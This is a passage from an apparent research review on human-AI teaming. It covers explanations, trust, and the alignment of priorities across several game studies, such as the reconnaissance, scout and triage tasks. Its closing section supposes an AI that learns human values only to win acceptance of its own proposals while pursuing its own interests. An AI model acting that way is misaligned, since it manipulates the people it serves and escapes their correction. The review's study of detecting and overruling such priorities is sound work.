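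The researchers then tested whether having the AI consider the human's beliefs would also improve joint play. In their example, two players need a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire, and the hydrant is closer to the human. An AI that expects the human to take the nearest tool whatever the AI does will make a long trip to the extinguisher. An AI that expects the human to respond to its movements can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to the human, which saves time overall.

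In the joint-play experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AIs. The most successful AI had trained with a simulated partner that inferred its intentions and responded to them. It did significantly better than an AI whose simulated partner copied human moves but did not make such inferences (p < 0.0001). It also outperformed two AIs trained with a wide variety of partners.

This is a clearer gain in joint performance than any of the message studies found for players as a whole. But the AIs also behaved differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of revealing a goal. The best-performing AI did not receive the bonus for being easy to read. It may have done better because people understood it, because it predicted their responses more accurately, or both.

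### When there is time to discuss

Movement suits fast games because players have to watch it anyway. In slower games, a team can read and discuss the AI's reasons. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players and 16 AI agents in two quiz tournaments. Teams of up to three people chose two AI teammates for each game. The teams competed with one another, but the humans and AIs on each team shared a score.

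In the bonus rounds, the humans first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw each AI's answer, confidence and written explanation before making a final choice. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Choosing the better of the two AI answers on every question would have been right 78% of the time, so the teams did better than either side could have alone.

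The explanations' contribution is less clear. One of the researchers watched recordings of the discussions and noted why teams revised their answers. The reason was the AIs' agreement in 55% of these decisions, the players' own knowledge in 35%, and explanations in only 4.4%, although players may also have used explanations without saying so.

People abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they saw explanations that cited specific clues from the question, which suggests that these explanations were more persuasive. In one case, a team agreed with one of its AIs, which was 95% confident. The other AI gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The team preferred the second AI's explanation because it cited the question, and switched to its answer, which was right.

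Gor and colleagues found that coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs that an AI's answer was right. But people tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question. Of the strongest predictors, only the use of evidence from the question was linked to both correct answers and people's choices.

In the faster rounds, teams had to decide whether to let an AI answer by itself before they knew its answer. If they didn't trust it, they could mute it for the rest of the game. Its recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether they muted it. The researchers estimated that muting earned eight of the nine teams more points on average than leaving the AI on would have, but 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have. An AI's track record can thus help people decide when to rely on it, even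 without reasons for its answers, but they may lose points while they learn.

The study was observational and had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations added. Good evidence may also be easier for an AI to cite when its answer is right, which would make its explanations look more effective than they are.

### Why the messages rarely helped

Divided attention is the most obvious reason for the poor results in the fast games. It would explain the slower Minecraft experts, the text that people failed to notice and the burger cooks who ignored their messages. But if the main problem were having to look away from the game, speech should have helped. In the soup game, people who heard the messages scored an average of only 3 points more than those who read them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the fetcher game, people could study the display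 without losing points, yet the display still made no difference. Amitai and colleagues suggest that the display may have caused short bursts of overload that a workload questionnaire would miss, but their experiment didn't measure these.

The fetcher's display may have added too little to what people could work out themselves. A worker who steps right can guess, without the display, that the fetcher has ruled out the stations on the left. Of the people who never saw the display, 40% wrote that they tried to signal their destination early. Similarly, a cook who sees the AI carry an onion towards the pot learns little from a message describing that action. The benefit to Minecraft novices fits this account, since they probably had more to learn than the experts.

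However, new information wasn't always enough to improve performance. The Minecraft tree helped people predict the AI's actions but didn't improve their building times, perhaps because knowing the AI's next job rarely changed what the human needed to do. Researchers could test this in the fetcher game by calculating how many steps a worker would save by knowing the fetcher's guess perfectly. If the saving were close to zero, even an excellent explanation couldn't improve the score much.

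Fernandes and Sardinha think part of the problem is that some AIs have no plan they could explain. Their Manager reacted to each moment of the game, so an honest message about its current choice could be out of date almost immediately. They propose an AI that keeps to its choices for longer and models what the human is trying to do. This might repair the bond players feel, but their account is less convincing as a general explanation for the scores. The Minecraft AI followed fixed rules within each phase of the building, and its explanations still slowed the experts. Zhang and colleagues' AI had a model of the human, yet it didn't improve the team's score.

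Several of these results are uncertain because the samples were small, but they don't suggest that the studies missed a large benefit. Fernandes and Sardinha could reliably detect only differences of about 0.86 standard deviations or more. They observed a difference of about half a standard deviation, in favour of no explanation. Scores in the burger game were also lower when the AI sent messages. The fetcher study was much larger and found almost no difference.

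Explanations can still help some people without raising the average score. If they help novices but slow experts down, the average will depend on who takes part. Participants in the soup experiment rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10, so we can't learn much about beginners from it.

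## What happens when the AI ranks outcomes differently from the human?

An AI whose priorities differ from the human's could lower the team's score. It could also not affect the score but make the human less trusting and the work more tiring. Explanations would serve a different purpose in each case, so it helps to look first at games in which the goals differ and the AI gives no explanations.

### A search through a town

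In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) used a game in which the participant controls a soldier who searches a town for gunmen, site by site. At each site, a drone reports the chance of a threat. A program, which the researchers call the robot, then recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, and the participant decides. A soldier who meets a gunman without the vehicle loses 5 health points. The vehicle prevents the injury but takes about 15 seconds to deploy.

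A mission has 40 sites and a 25-minute limit. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) report in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that 23 of the sites contained threats. Sending the vehicle to every site would take about 10 minutes, and never sending it would mean losing 115 health points.

As in the two-route example, the human and the robot each put a weight w on health and 1 − w on time, and their weights can differ. The robot also has some advance information, hidden from the human, about where threats are likely. Its recommendations therefore depend on both this information and its weights.

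Before each mission, participants set a slider to show how much they cared about health compared with time. The researchers used that answer to score the mission:

Performance = w × health left (%) + (1 − w) × time left (%)

Someone who finishes with 90% of their health and 30% of their time scores 78 if their w is 0.8, but 60 if it is 0.5. The score depends only on the human's priorities, so a robot doesn't raise it merely by persuading people to follow its own.

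### Inferring weights from choices

The robot can't see the slider. It estimates the participant's weights from their decisions, using a method called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. The inverse version starts with behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. After each site, the robot updates its belief about every possible health weight:

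New belief in w ∝ earlier belief in w × probability of the human's choice if their weight is w

The robot calculates that probability by assuming that people automatically follow a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust in the robot. Otherwise, they compare the options themselves and usually pick the one that is better by their own weights.

Suppose the robot considers health weights of 0.5 and 0.8 equally likely, and the participant's trust is 0.6. The robot recommends entering a dangerous building without the vehicle. Someone deciding for themselves would send the vehicle 18% of the time with a health weight of 0.5 and 97% of the time with a health weight of 0.8. If the participant sends the vehicle, the robot's belief in 0.8 rises from 50% to 84%. If the participant follows the advice, the belief falls only to 40%. The robot learns less in this case because the participant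 may simply have trusted it.

Bhat and colleagues compared three strategies.

| Strategy | What the robot assumes about the human's weights | Weights behind its recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Non-learner | They match its own | Its own |
| Non-adaptive learner | It learns them from choices | Its own |
| Adaptive learner | It learns them from choices | The human's, as far as it has learned them |

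The non-learner and the non-adaptive learner have the same goal but may still give different advice. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) point out in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* that a robot with a better estimate of the human's weights can better predict when the human will ignore its advice, and it plans accordingly.

### Two experiments with different starting points

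All 54 participants were University of Michigan students. Each played three missions, one with each strategy, in varying order. In the first experiment, with 30 people, the robot started with a good estimate of what players want, based on earlier players of the same game, most of whom cared more about health than time. In the second, with 24 people, it started by treating every weight as equally likely.

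| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

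When the robot started with a good estimate of the human's weights, adopting those weights brought no clear gain. The only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot in future (3.7 out of 7) than on the robot that didn't learn (4.3). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive robot's small adjustments made it harder to predict. They also think its weights were already so close to the players' that it had little to adapt to. If so, this experiment is closer to a shared-goal baseline than to a test of differing goals.

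Without a starting estimate, the adaptive robot won much more trust, and people followed seven more of its recommendations per mission. They also reported a lower workload and less frustration and believed they had performed better, but their actual performance did not differ significantly between the robots.

Bhat and colleagues describe this as the same objective performance, but a study of 24 people is too small to support that claim. If the same person's scores in two missions were moderately correlated (0.5), the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The observed gap between the adaptive robot and the non-learner was 5.7 points.

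Comparing the two experiments also hints at a real loss in performance. The non-learner's missions scored about 16 points lower in the second experiment than in the first, while the adaptive robot's scored only 4 points lower. But the experiments had different participants, without random assignment, so other differences between the groups could be responsible.

### Why trust and score can separate

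Bhat and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the information on the screen. Participants saw the drone's threat estimate and the average search time with and without the vehicle, which was usually enough for them to decide for themselves. They made much the same choices whichever robot they had, but they had to reject about 12 recommendations per mission from the non-learner, compared with about 4 from the adaptive robot. On this account, participants made up for the difference in goals by doing more of the thinking, so the difference reduced trust and increased workload instead of lowering the score.

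This protection depends on the human being able to check the advice and refuse it. A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) found a different result when it compared robots that made right and wrong assumptions about their human partner's attitude to risk. Wrong assumptions significantly reduced both the team's reward and the number of tasks it completed, in simulations and with real people. This may be because the robots acted themselves, so the human couldn't cancel a mistake just by ignoring it.

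Trust is also an unreliable sign of shared priorities. In simulations of the reconnaissance game, Bhat and colleagues found that robots with the wrong weights lost the simulated human's trust only when threats were common. When threats were rare, the human and the robot mostly preferred the same action, so trust stayed high. Trust could also be low when the two shared priorities, as happened when both were extremely cautious. The robot recommended the vehicle because it was the better choice on average, but the simulated human judged each recommendation by its outcome, and so considered the vehicle a waste of time when the search found no gunman.

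Other work on human-robot teams also finds that higher trust does not always accompany better performance. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports no significant linear relationship between changes in trust and the reward earned, whatever the workload, although trust tended to fall as the risk of failure rose. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the most productive scenario had the lowest trust and the least productive had the highest. The simulation had no human players, so it shows that this pattern is possible under the model's assumptions, but not how often it happens.

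### Refusing a partner's plan

In the reconnaissance game, people could accept or reject each piece of advice. Lee's (2024) master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, tested a single all-or-nothing decision. The 132 participants imagined being doctors who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had separate scores from 1 to 5 for profit, relationship with the clinic and severity of condition.

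The instructions told participants to maximise the total number of points and to make their patients' relationship points exceed the profit points by at least 10. Participants lost 10% of the total for each point they fell short of that target.

After choosing their patients, participants were told about a partner that had supposedly done the same task. They read a short description of the partner's priorities and saw its point totals, but not which patients it had picked. They could then keep their own list or delegate the decision by accepting the partner's list. Lee varied whether the fictional partner was presented as a human or an automated system, and whether it pursued both goals or ignored the relationship target.

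| Partner | Followed both goals | Ignored the target |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 24 delegated | 0 delegated |
| Automated | 15 delegated | 0 delegated |

None of the 66 people who could delegate to a misaligned partner did so, while 39 of the 66 with an aligned partner did. The partner's goals clearly mattered more than whether the partner was a person or a machine.

But the misaligned partner's plan was also worse under the rules participants had just learned. It had the same raw total as the aligned plan but missed the target, so accepting it meant taking the penalty. Participants may have rejected it because it was a bad plan, without caring much about the goals behind it. To tell whether the goals mattered, an experimenter would need a partner with different priorities whose plan still suited the participant. The Colored Trails agent SIGAL was such a partner. It pursued only its own score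 but often made offers that people gained from accepting.

The aligned partner didn't fully share every participant's goals either. Although the instructions set the goals, 42 of the 132 participants added their own, and 38 of these put the sickest patients first. Several said that severity should always come first in health care. Their lists averaged about 146 points on the experimenter's score, slightly below the best possible 153, but may have served their own priorities better. These added goals may help explain why 27 people turned down a partner that had found the highest-scoring list.

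In interviews, participants often said they expected to be able to discuss reasons with a human partner, but they rarely thought this would be possible with an automated one. Some also accepted the human's list to spare the partner's feelings or help their career, which may account for part of the difference between 24 and 15.

### The productive partner that people avoided

Participants in the triage task had good reason to refuse a partner whose plan would lose them points. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people also avoid partners that earn the team many points. In their game, a human and an AI collected moving targets worth up to 15 points each, and a target disappeared once either player reached it. The official goal was to maximize the team score, but the screen also showed each player's own score.

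The researchers built five AI agents from the same planning program. The first, called Ignorant, pursued whatever earned it the most points and had no information about which target the human had clicked. The other four left the human's chosen target alone, and three of them made further concessions. The analysis covered 287 people. Each played with two of the agents, both when targets were scarce and when they were plentiful, and chose the one they preferred.

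| Agent | What it did | Chosen when targets were scarce | Chosen when targets were plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Ignored the human's plans | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Left the human's targets alone | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also stayed in the other half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Also slowed down to the human's pace | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Also went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

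When targets were scarce, teams with Ignorant scored highest, closely followed by teams with Omit. When targets were plentiful, teams with Omit scored slightly but not significantly higher. People could therefore have a considerate partner with little or no loss in team score. The less productive Bottom-Feeder was popular only when targets were scarce, because it left the valuable ones to the human. When targets were plentiful, people could see that it was wasting time on poor ones.

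People preferred agents whose score was close to their own, and they minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. Neither the human's score nor the AI's score reliably predicted which agent people chose. When targets were scarce, people also avoided agents that took targets the human was already chasing. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want a partner that leaves them a meaningful part of the work.

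Goals can conflict even in a game with a common team score. Everyone received $5 however well they played, so participants were free to care about their own contribution as well as the team's total. Bottom-Feeder shows that an AI's formal objective is a poor predictor of how people will receive it. Its designers reversed the target values, so it ranked targets in the opposite order from the human, and the two rarely competed as a result.

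### When a misaligned assistant does better

Bottom-Feeder was popular but didn't produce the best team score. But Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, show mathematically that an assistant whose preferences differ from the human's can sometimes improve the result. In their model, the assistant picks a few options from a longer list, and the human chooses among those. The human has a true order of preference but sometimes gets it wrong.

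In one example, a driver chooses among three routes. She usually recognises the best one, but 10% of the time she mistakes the second-best for it. If an assistant that shares her preferences shows her its top two routes, she still makes this mistake 10% of the time. If a misaligned assistant ranks the best route first and the worst second, it shows her those two. She never confuses them, so she always takes the best.

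Suppose the routes are worth 10, 8 and 0 points to her. The table compares her average result with that of another driver who has the same preferences but chooses at random.

| Routes shown | Driver who errs 10% of the time | Driver who chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| All three, no assistant | 9.8 | 6 |
| Best and second-best | 9.8 | 9 |
| Best and worst | 10 | 5 |
| Second-best and worst | 8 | 4 |

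The assistant that shows the best and worst routes helps the careful driver but leaves the random one worse off than with no assistant. Someone who can't tell the options apart needs every option on the list to be good. If the assistant leaves out the best route, both drivers lose out, however well they choose from the rest.

Song and colleagues prove more general versions of these results for assistants that also make random errors. An assistant that swaps two of the human's least valued options leaves the human better off than one that shares the human's order, while an assistant that moves the most valued option down leaves the human worse off. If only the best option has any value, the ideal assistant ranks it first and all the others in reverse order. Swapping two options in between tends to help when the human is reasonably accurate and some other option is worth far more than those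 two. It does harm when the human makes many errors or both options are close to the top.

An error-prone human can therefore be better off with a misaligned assistant, but only if the errors are limited and the assistant disagrees about options that hardly matter. The evidence comes from proofs and simulations, with no human participants. The model also assumes that the order in which the assistant lists the options doesn't affect the human's choice, which Song and colleagues consider almost certainly untrue of real people.

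An assistant that serves many people can't match everyone's preferences. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want another, the assistant that produces the highest average benefit will follow the majority and may leave the minority worse off than if they had chosen without it. A little randomness in what it shows can sometimes prevent this, because users who like an unusual option gain a lot when it appears, and the rest can usually ignore it.

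### What an explanation could still fix

In the reconnaissance game, explaining the robot's weights would probably have raised scores only slightly, since players made similar choices with every robot. It could have reduced their workload by telling them which kinds of advice to discount. Sharing the robot's advance information about threats could help more. A player who rejects the robot's advice because it weights speed too heavily also loses the threat information behind that advice. If the robot stated its threat estimate separately, the player could use the estimate and apply their own weights.

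Better explanations might not have increased delegation in the triage task. People who put severity first might have trusted the "aligned" partner less if an explanation had made clear that it was maximising total points, and given their priorities, they would have been right to. They also had no way to tell the partner what they wanted, and explanations alone would not have changed that.

Mayer and colleagues' participants rated their understanding of all five agents' intentions about equally. They complained that the agent called Ignorant took their targets. Explaining why it did so would not have solved this main problem, because the agent would have had to behave differently.

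When the assistant chooses which options to show, the human can't overrule an omission they don't know about. An explanation could list what the assistant left out and why. This would protect a driver whose assistant had hidden the best route. But if the assistant had hidden only the second-best route, listing it would bring back the one option the driver might mistake for the best.

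## Can explanations bring the AI's priorities into line with the human's?

The adaptive robot in the reconnaissance game learned players' weights from their choices, but players never saw what it had learned. If it misjudged them, they could only keep rejecting its advice until its estimate improved. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which the robots also explain their proposals. The explanations are meant to show people what the robots have misunderstood, so that they can give more useful feedback.

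### The scout exploration game

A human commander leads three robot scouts across a dangerous area, mapped as a 20-by-20 grid of tiles. The scouts have to find a safe path from a base in the bottom right corner to a destination in the top left. Any tile may hold a device, which stays hidden until a scout comes close. The commander sees only what the scouts have uncovered and can't steer them directly.

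On the way, the scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore tiles and collect gold bricks. These aims compete, because a detour for gold takes time. The commander's weights for the four aims are percentages that add up to 100, which Yuan and colleagues call a value function. Before the game, the software randomly gives the commander one of seven value functions. In four of them, one aim dominates. In two, a pair of aims matter equally, and in the last, every aim except gold matters.

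The scouts share the commander's objective but don't know what it is, because they don't receive the value function. They start by giving each aim a weight of 25% and have to work out the real percentages as they play.

### One round

At the start of each round, every scout proposes the path that is best under the scouts' current estimate. The scouts would learn most by proposing the paths they were least sure about, but Yuan and colleagues worried that this would make them look unreliable. If all three paths avoid suspicious devices but devices come first in the commander's value function, the commander can tell what the scouts have got wrong.

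Some versions of the game show an explanation with each path. A brief explanation might be that the path ranks in the top 1% for saving time. A full explanation also covers what the scout would give up, such as exploration and gold, and how the scouts' weights on the four aims are changing.

The commander accepts or rejects each path, then rates how satisfying the proposals and explanations were. The scouts use only the acceptances and rejections to estimate the commander's values. The software uses the ratings to choose the wording of later explanations, and shortens messages that it would otherwise repeat.

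Scouts whose paths the commander accepted follow them as far as they can. The others make a new plan from the updated estimate. They can't propose again in the same round, because the commander could then steer them by rejecting paths until they proposed the one the commander wanted.

### How a yes or no changes the estimate

The main part of the scouts' calculation, in simplified form, is:

New weight = old weight + step × (answer − expected chance of acceptance) × effect on that aim

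The answer is 1 if the commander accepts the path and 0 if not. The effect is how much more of an aim the team would achieve with the path than without it.

Suppose a path saves one unit of time, costs one unit of gold and leaves the other two aims unchanged. If each aim has a weight of 25%, the gain and loss cancel out, so the scouts estimate a 0.5 probability that the commander will accept. If the step is 0.1 and the commander accepts, the weight on time rises by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, to 30%, and the weight on gold falls to 20%.

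If the scouts propose another path with the same trade-off, they now have more reason to expect it to be accepted. Suppose they estimate the chance of acceptance at 73%.

| Answer to the second path | Weight on time | Weight on gold |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 32.7% | 17.3% |
| Reject | 22.7% | 27.3% |

The expected answer changes the weights by less than 3 percentage points, while the surprising one changes them by more than 7.

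The scouts also consider the answers that the commander didn't give. The commander can accept or reject each of three paths, so there are eight possible answers. The scouts assume that a helpful commander will tend to choose the answer that brings their estimate closest to the true values. They therefore compare the actual answer with the alternatives and move their estimate further in the direction that distinguishes that answer from the others. But the commander can choose the most helpful answer only by knowing what the scouts currently believe, and explanations could help with that.

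### What the scouts and the players learned

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned students to three groups. The scouts in all three used the same learning program. The analysis covers 135 people, 45 in each group.

| | Proposal only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown with each path | A sentence describing it | Its main benefit | Its benefits and costs, and changes in the scouts' weights |
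| Match between scouts' estimate and true values | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time (minutes) | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The match is Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of importance in two lists. Four aims form six pairs. If the scouts have five pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Random orders average 0. Without ties, correlations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 mean that about 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs are in the right order.

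Feedback alone significantly improved the scouts' estimate (p = 0.007), and explanations improved it further. The difference between the groups was already significant a quarter of the way through the game and lasted until the end (p < 0.001). The scouts learned about equally well with brief and full explanations.

Participants also used sliders to guess the percentages that the scouts were currently using. Without explanations, their guesses did not improve over about 15 rounds of proposals (p = 0.78). Guesses improved with explanations, and from the halfway point the group with full explanations guessed significantly better than both other groups. However, this comparison favours the full explanations, because they included changes in the percentages that participants had to guess.

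Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. They left the effect on task performance to future work, so the experiment doesn't show that better-informed scouts achieved more of what the commander valued.

A better ranking of the aims wouldn't guarantee better choices, because two sets of weights can rank the aims in the same order and still favour different paths, as in the route game.

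### What the explanations added

The scouts learned only from acceptances and rejections, so the explanations must have worked by changing which paths people accepted. This is plausible because a line on a half-hidden map doesn't show what taking the path would achieve. A commander who must prioritize time may not notice that the blue path is among the fastest, and the brief explanation supplies that fact.

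But the commander can use that fact without thinking about the scouts' priorities. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give another group the expected time, gold and exploration for each path without saying which aim the scout was pursuing. If the scouts learned equally well from that group, the benefit would come from information about the path, not from two-way communication about values.

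The results for the full explanations support the same conclusion. People who received them understood the scouts better and played about ten minutes longer than people with brief explanations, but the scouts didn't learn significantly more from their feedback. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these players may have had no attention left for the extra detail. Alternatively, with only eight possible answers per round, a rough understanding may have been enough to find the best one.

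The analysis leaves out 13 people whose alignment results were unusually high or low, which is a weakness because alignment was the outcome the experiment measured. The differences in the scouts' estimates are probably too large for these exclusions to explain, but their exact size is less certain as a result.

### Asking about a gap

The scouts used explanations to justify paths they had already chosen. A robot can instead point out what it doesn't know. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright but moves it past a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

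Their program measures how much each feature, such as distance from the laptop, varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the variation in two sets of simulated movements, one that accounts for the feature and one that ignores it. If the demonstrator seems to have paid little attention to the feature, the robot names it, says it is unsure how to handle it, and asks for more demonstrations.

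Merker and colleagues tested these requests with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations after three kinds of request:

| Before the new demonstrations | Change in the quality of the learned objective |
|---|---|
| The robot gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot performed the task as it currently understood it | −0.016 |
| The robot named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

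Naming the feature worked significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001). Watching the robot was no better than no guidance, which fits the scout game, where players struggled to guess the scouts' values from their proposals.

The changes were small on the study's normalised scale, and better demonstrations may not be the only cause. When the robot had named a feature, the learning program gave the new demonstrations extra weight as evidence about that feature. The experimenters also made sure the robot always named the right feature, whereas in practice the program could pick the wrong one.

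### Different ways to explain an objective

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides reward explanations into those that describe the features and weights and those that show the resulting behaviour. The route game, in which the AI gives time a weight of 0.8 and health a weight of 0.2, can illustrate both kinds.

| Explanation | Example from the route game |
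|---|---|
| All features and weights | Time 0.8, health 0.2 |
| Only the most important features | Time matters most |
| A broader concept that combines features | Speed before safety |
| The best and worst behaviour by the AI's objective | Best: the fast route. Worst: the safe route |
| Behaviour in selected situations | What the AI does at several levels of risk |
| Each action's value, split by aim | Fast route: a cost of 1.6 for time and 0.6 for health |

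People may not be able to predict the AI's actions from an exact list of its weights, especially if there are many features. Examples of its behaviour avoid the arithmetic, but someone has to choose them well. One method that Sanneman and Shah describe picks situations in which the AI's best and worst actions differ most in value. In the route game, this difference is largest when there is no risk of injury. The human would also take the fast route in that case, so these examples would not show the disagreement.

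Sanneman and Shah propose four tests of whether people have understood an objective. People could describe it freely, choose its features from a list and weight them, pick the behaviour that it favours, or demonstrate the best behaviour themselves. The first two use the same score:

Score = items that the person's answer and the AI's objective share ÷ all items in either

In the route game, the AI's objective has three items: time, health, and the ranking of time above health. Someone who names both features but ranks health above time has two items in common with the AI, out of four distinct items between them, and scores 0.5.

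The 2021 paper proposes an experiment but doesn't carry it out. The expected results were that descriptions of weights would work better in simple tasks and examples of behaviour in complex ones, and that a second task would make both harder to understand without changing which was better. A later paper, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compares a broad range of these techniques.

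An earlier experiment suggests that one kind of explanation may not be enough to help people understand an agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people studied an agent playing a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, some saw maps of what it was paying attention to, some saw both and some saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

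### Spotting a plan with the wrong priorities

Understanding an AI's objective is useful if it helps people notice that a plan doesn't suit them. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan tested whether it does in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020). In their scenario, a robot delivering a package in an office building has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas.

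The robot explains its plan by comparing it with others. It describes an alternative that would do better on one aim, states how much worse that alternative would do on the others, and says that it judged the gain not worth the loss. It considers only alternatives that no other plan beats on every aim, since people would learn nothing about its priorities from its rejection of a plan that is worse on every aim.

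In the route game, the robot might say, "I could avoid an expected loss of 3 health points by taking 4 more minutes. I decided that this was not worth the extra time." If the human puts a weight of 0.8 on health and 0.2 on time, the health is worth 2.4 to them and the minutes 0.8, so the exchange is clearly worthwhile. The human can see that the robot has the wrong priorities without knowing its exact weights.

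Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people online and used valid answers from 99. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 for each second of travel, to use as their own preferences. They then judged whether the robot's plan was the best one at those prices. Half of the plans were the best, and the other half came from a robot with different priorities. Everyone saw the plan and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, but 50 of the 99 also saw a comparison with one to three alternative plans.

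The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher with the explanation (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The study's statistical model implies these chances for a typical participant and question:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot has the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Robot has different priorities | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people who faced a misaligned robot did slightly worse than chance, yet felt about as confident as people judging a well-aligned plan. Explanations raised confidence by 0.4 points on a 0-to-4 scale, but accuracy rose too, so the added confidence was at least partly justified.

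This is strong evidence that an explanation can expose a difference in priorities under favourable conditions. Participants had exact prices, could use a calculator and had passed a test of applying prices to plans. Most people don't know how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a collision. The explanation also gave participants alternatives that the other group would have had to find themselves, so the figures for those alternatives may have helped more than the robot's reasons. Participants only had to spot the problem and couldn't change the robot's priorities.

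### Correcting the explanation

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, combine detection with correction. In their example, a self-driving car learns from recordings in which drivers stop for people walking dogs, and no dog appears without a person. The car could have learned to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for anything on the road, including a plastic bag. More recordings of the same kind would not distinguish between these rules.

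In their method, the person asks the car to explain how it values stopping in a particular situation, and the car gives a number for each feature. If the number for dogs is close to zero, the person can reject the explanation, even though the car would have stopped correctly. The program then shows explanations from two other objectives that fit the recordings, and the person chooses the closer one. This repeats until the person approves the explanations for all the chosen situations.

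For simple objectives, each choice between two randomly generated explanations removes half of the remaining candidates on average. The number of choices needed to remove a share r of them is:

Choices = log₂(1/(1 − r))

Removing 99% therefore takes about seven choices. Real people would probably need more, since the formula assumes that they never choose the wrong explanation.

In five simulated tasks, this method predicted the preferred behaviour in new situations better than learning from demonstrations alone. For simple objectives, predictions from demonstrations alone stopped improving after 128 examples, even with up to 2,048. The form of the explanation also mattered. One type showed how strongly a feature affected the objective but not in which direction, so it could show that lava was important but not whether the agent should avoid it.

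Mahmud and colleagues report no test with human participants. A person using the method would have to understand the numbers, choose situations that expose the mistake, and have some assurance that the explanation described the objective the car actually used.

### Knowing what the robot believes

To teach a robot well, people need some idea of what it has already learned. Many mathematical models assume that people know this exactly. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and have the simulated human estimate the robot's belief from its actions. The program keeps 100 guesses about that belief. After each action, it gives more weight to the guesses that would have made the action likely and tends to discard the rest.

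They tested this in two games. In one, a human and a robot choose ingredients for a dish that only the human knows. In the other, they collect rewards on a grid, and the robot doesn't know which places the human likes. The robot learned the human's values more accurately than with three earlier methods. But all the humans were simulated, and the robot gave no explanations in words. The results show how useful an accurate idea of the robot's belief could be, but not whether people can form one or whether explanations would help.

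Li and colleagues varied how consistently the simulated human chose the most valuable action. The most consistent humans were the fastest to understand the robot's belief accurately, taking about 80 steps, compared with 140 for moderately consistent ones. Yet the robot learned more about the values of the moderately consistent humans. Li and colleagues infer that highly consistent humans are less likely to choose actions that teach the robot something. Understanding what a robot believes is thus different from correcting it. This helps to make sense of the scout game, where players given full explanations got better at understanding the robot's beliefs but not significantly better at correcting them.

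### What the AI does with the values it learns

All these methods for correcting an AI work only if its designers built it to adopt the human's values once it knows them. The scouts plan with the weights they estimate for the commander's values, so every correction changes what they do. The non-adaptive robot in the reconnaissance game also learned the human's weights, but used them only to predict when people would reject its advice. If the scouts worked that way and had interests of their own, clearer feedback could make them better at proposing paths the commander would accept, without making them serve the commander's aims.

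Honest trade-off explanations can expose a difference between the AI's priorities and the human's, whether or not the AI will change its own. If it won't, the human has to overrule or replace it.

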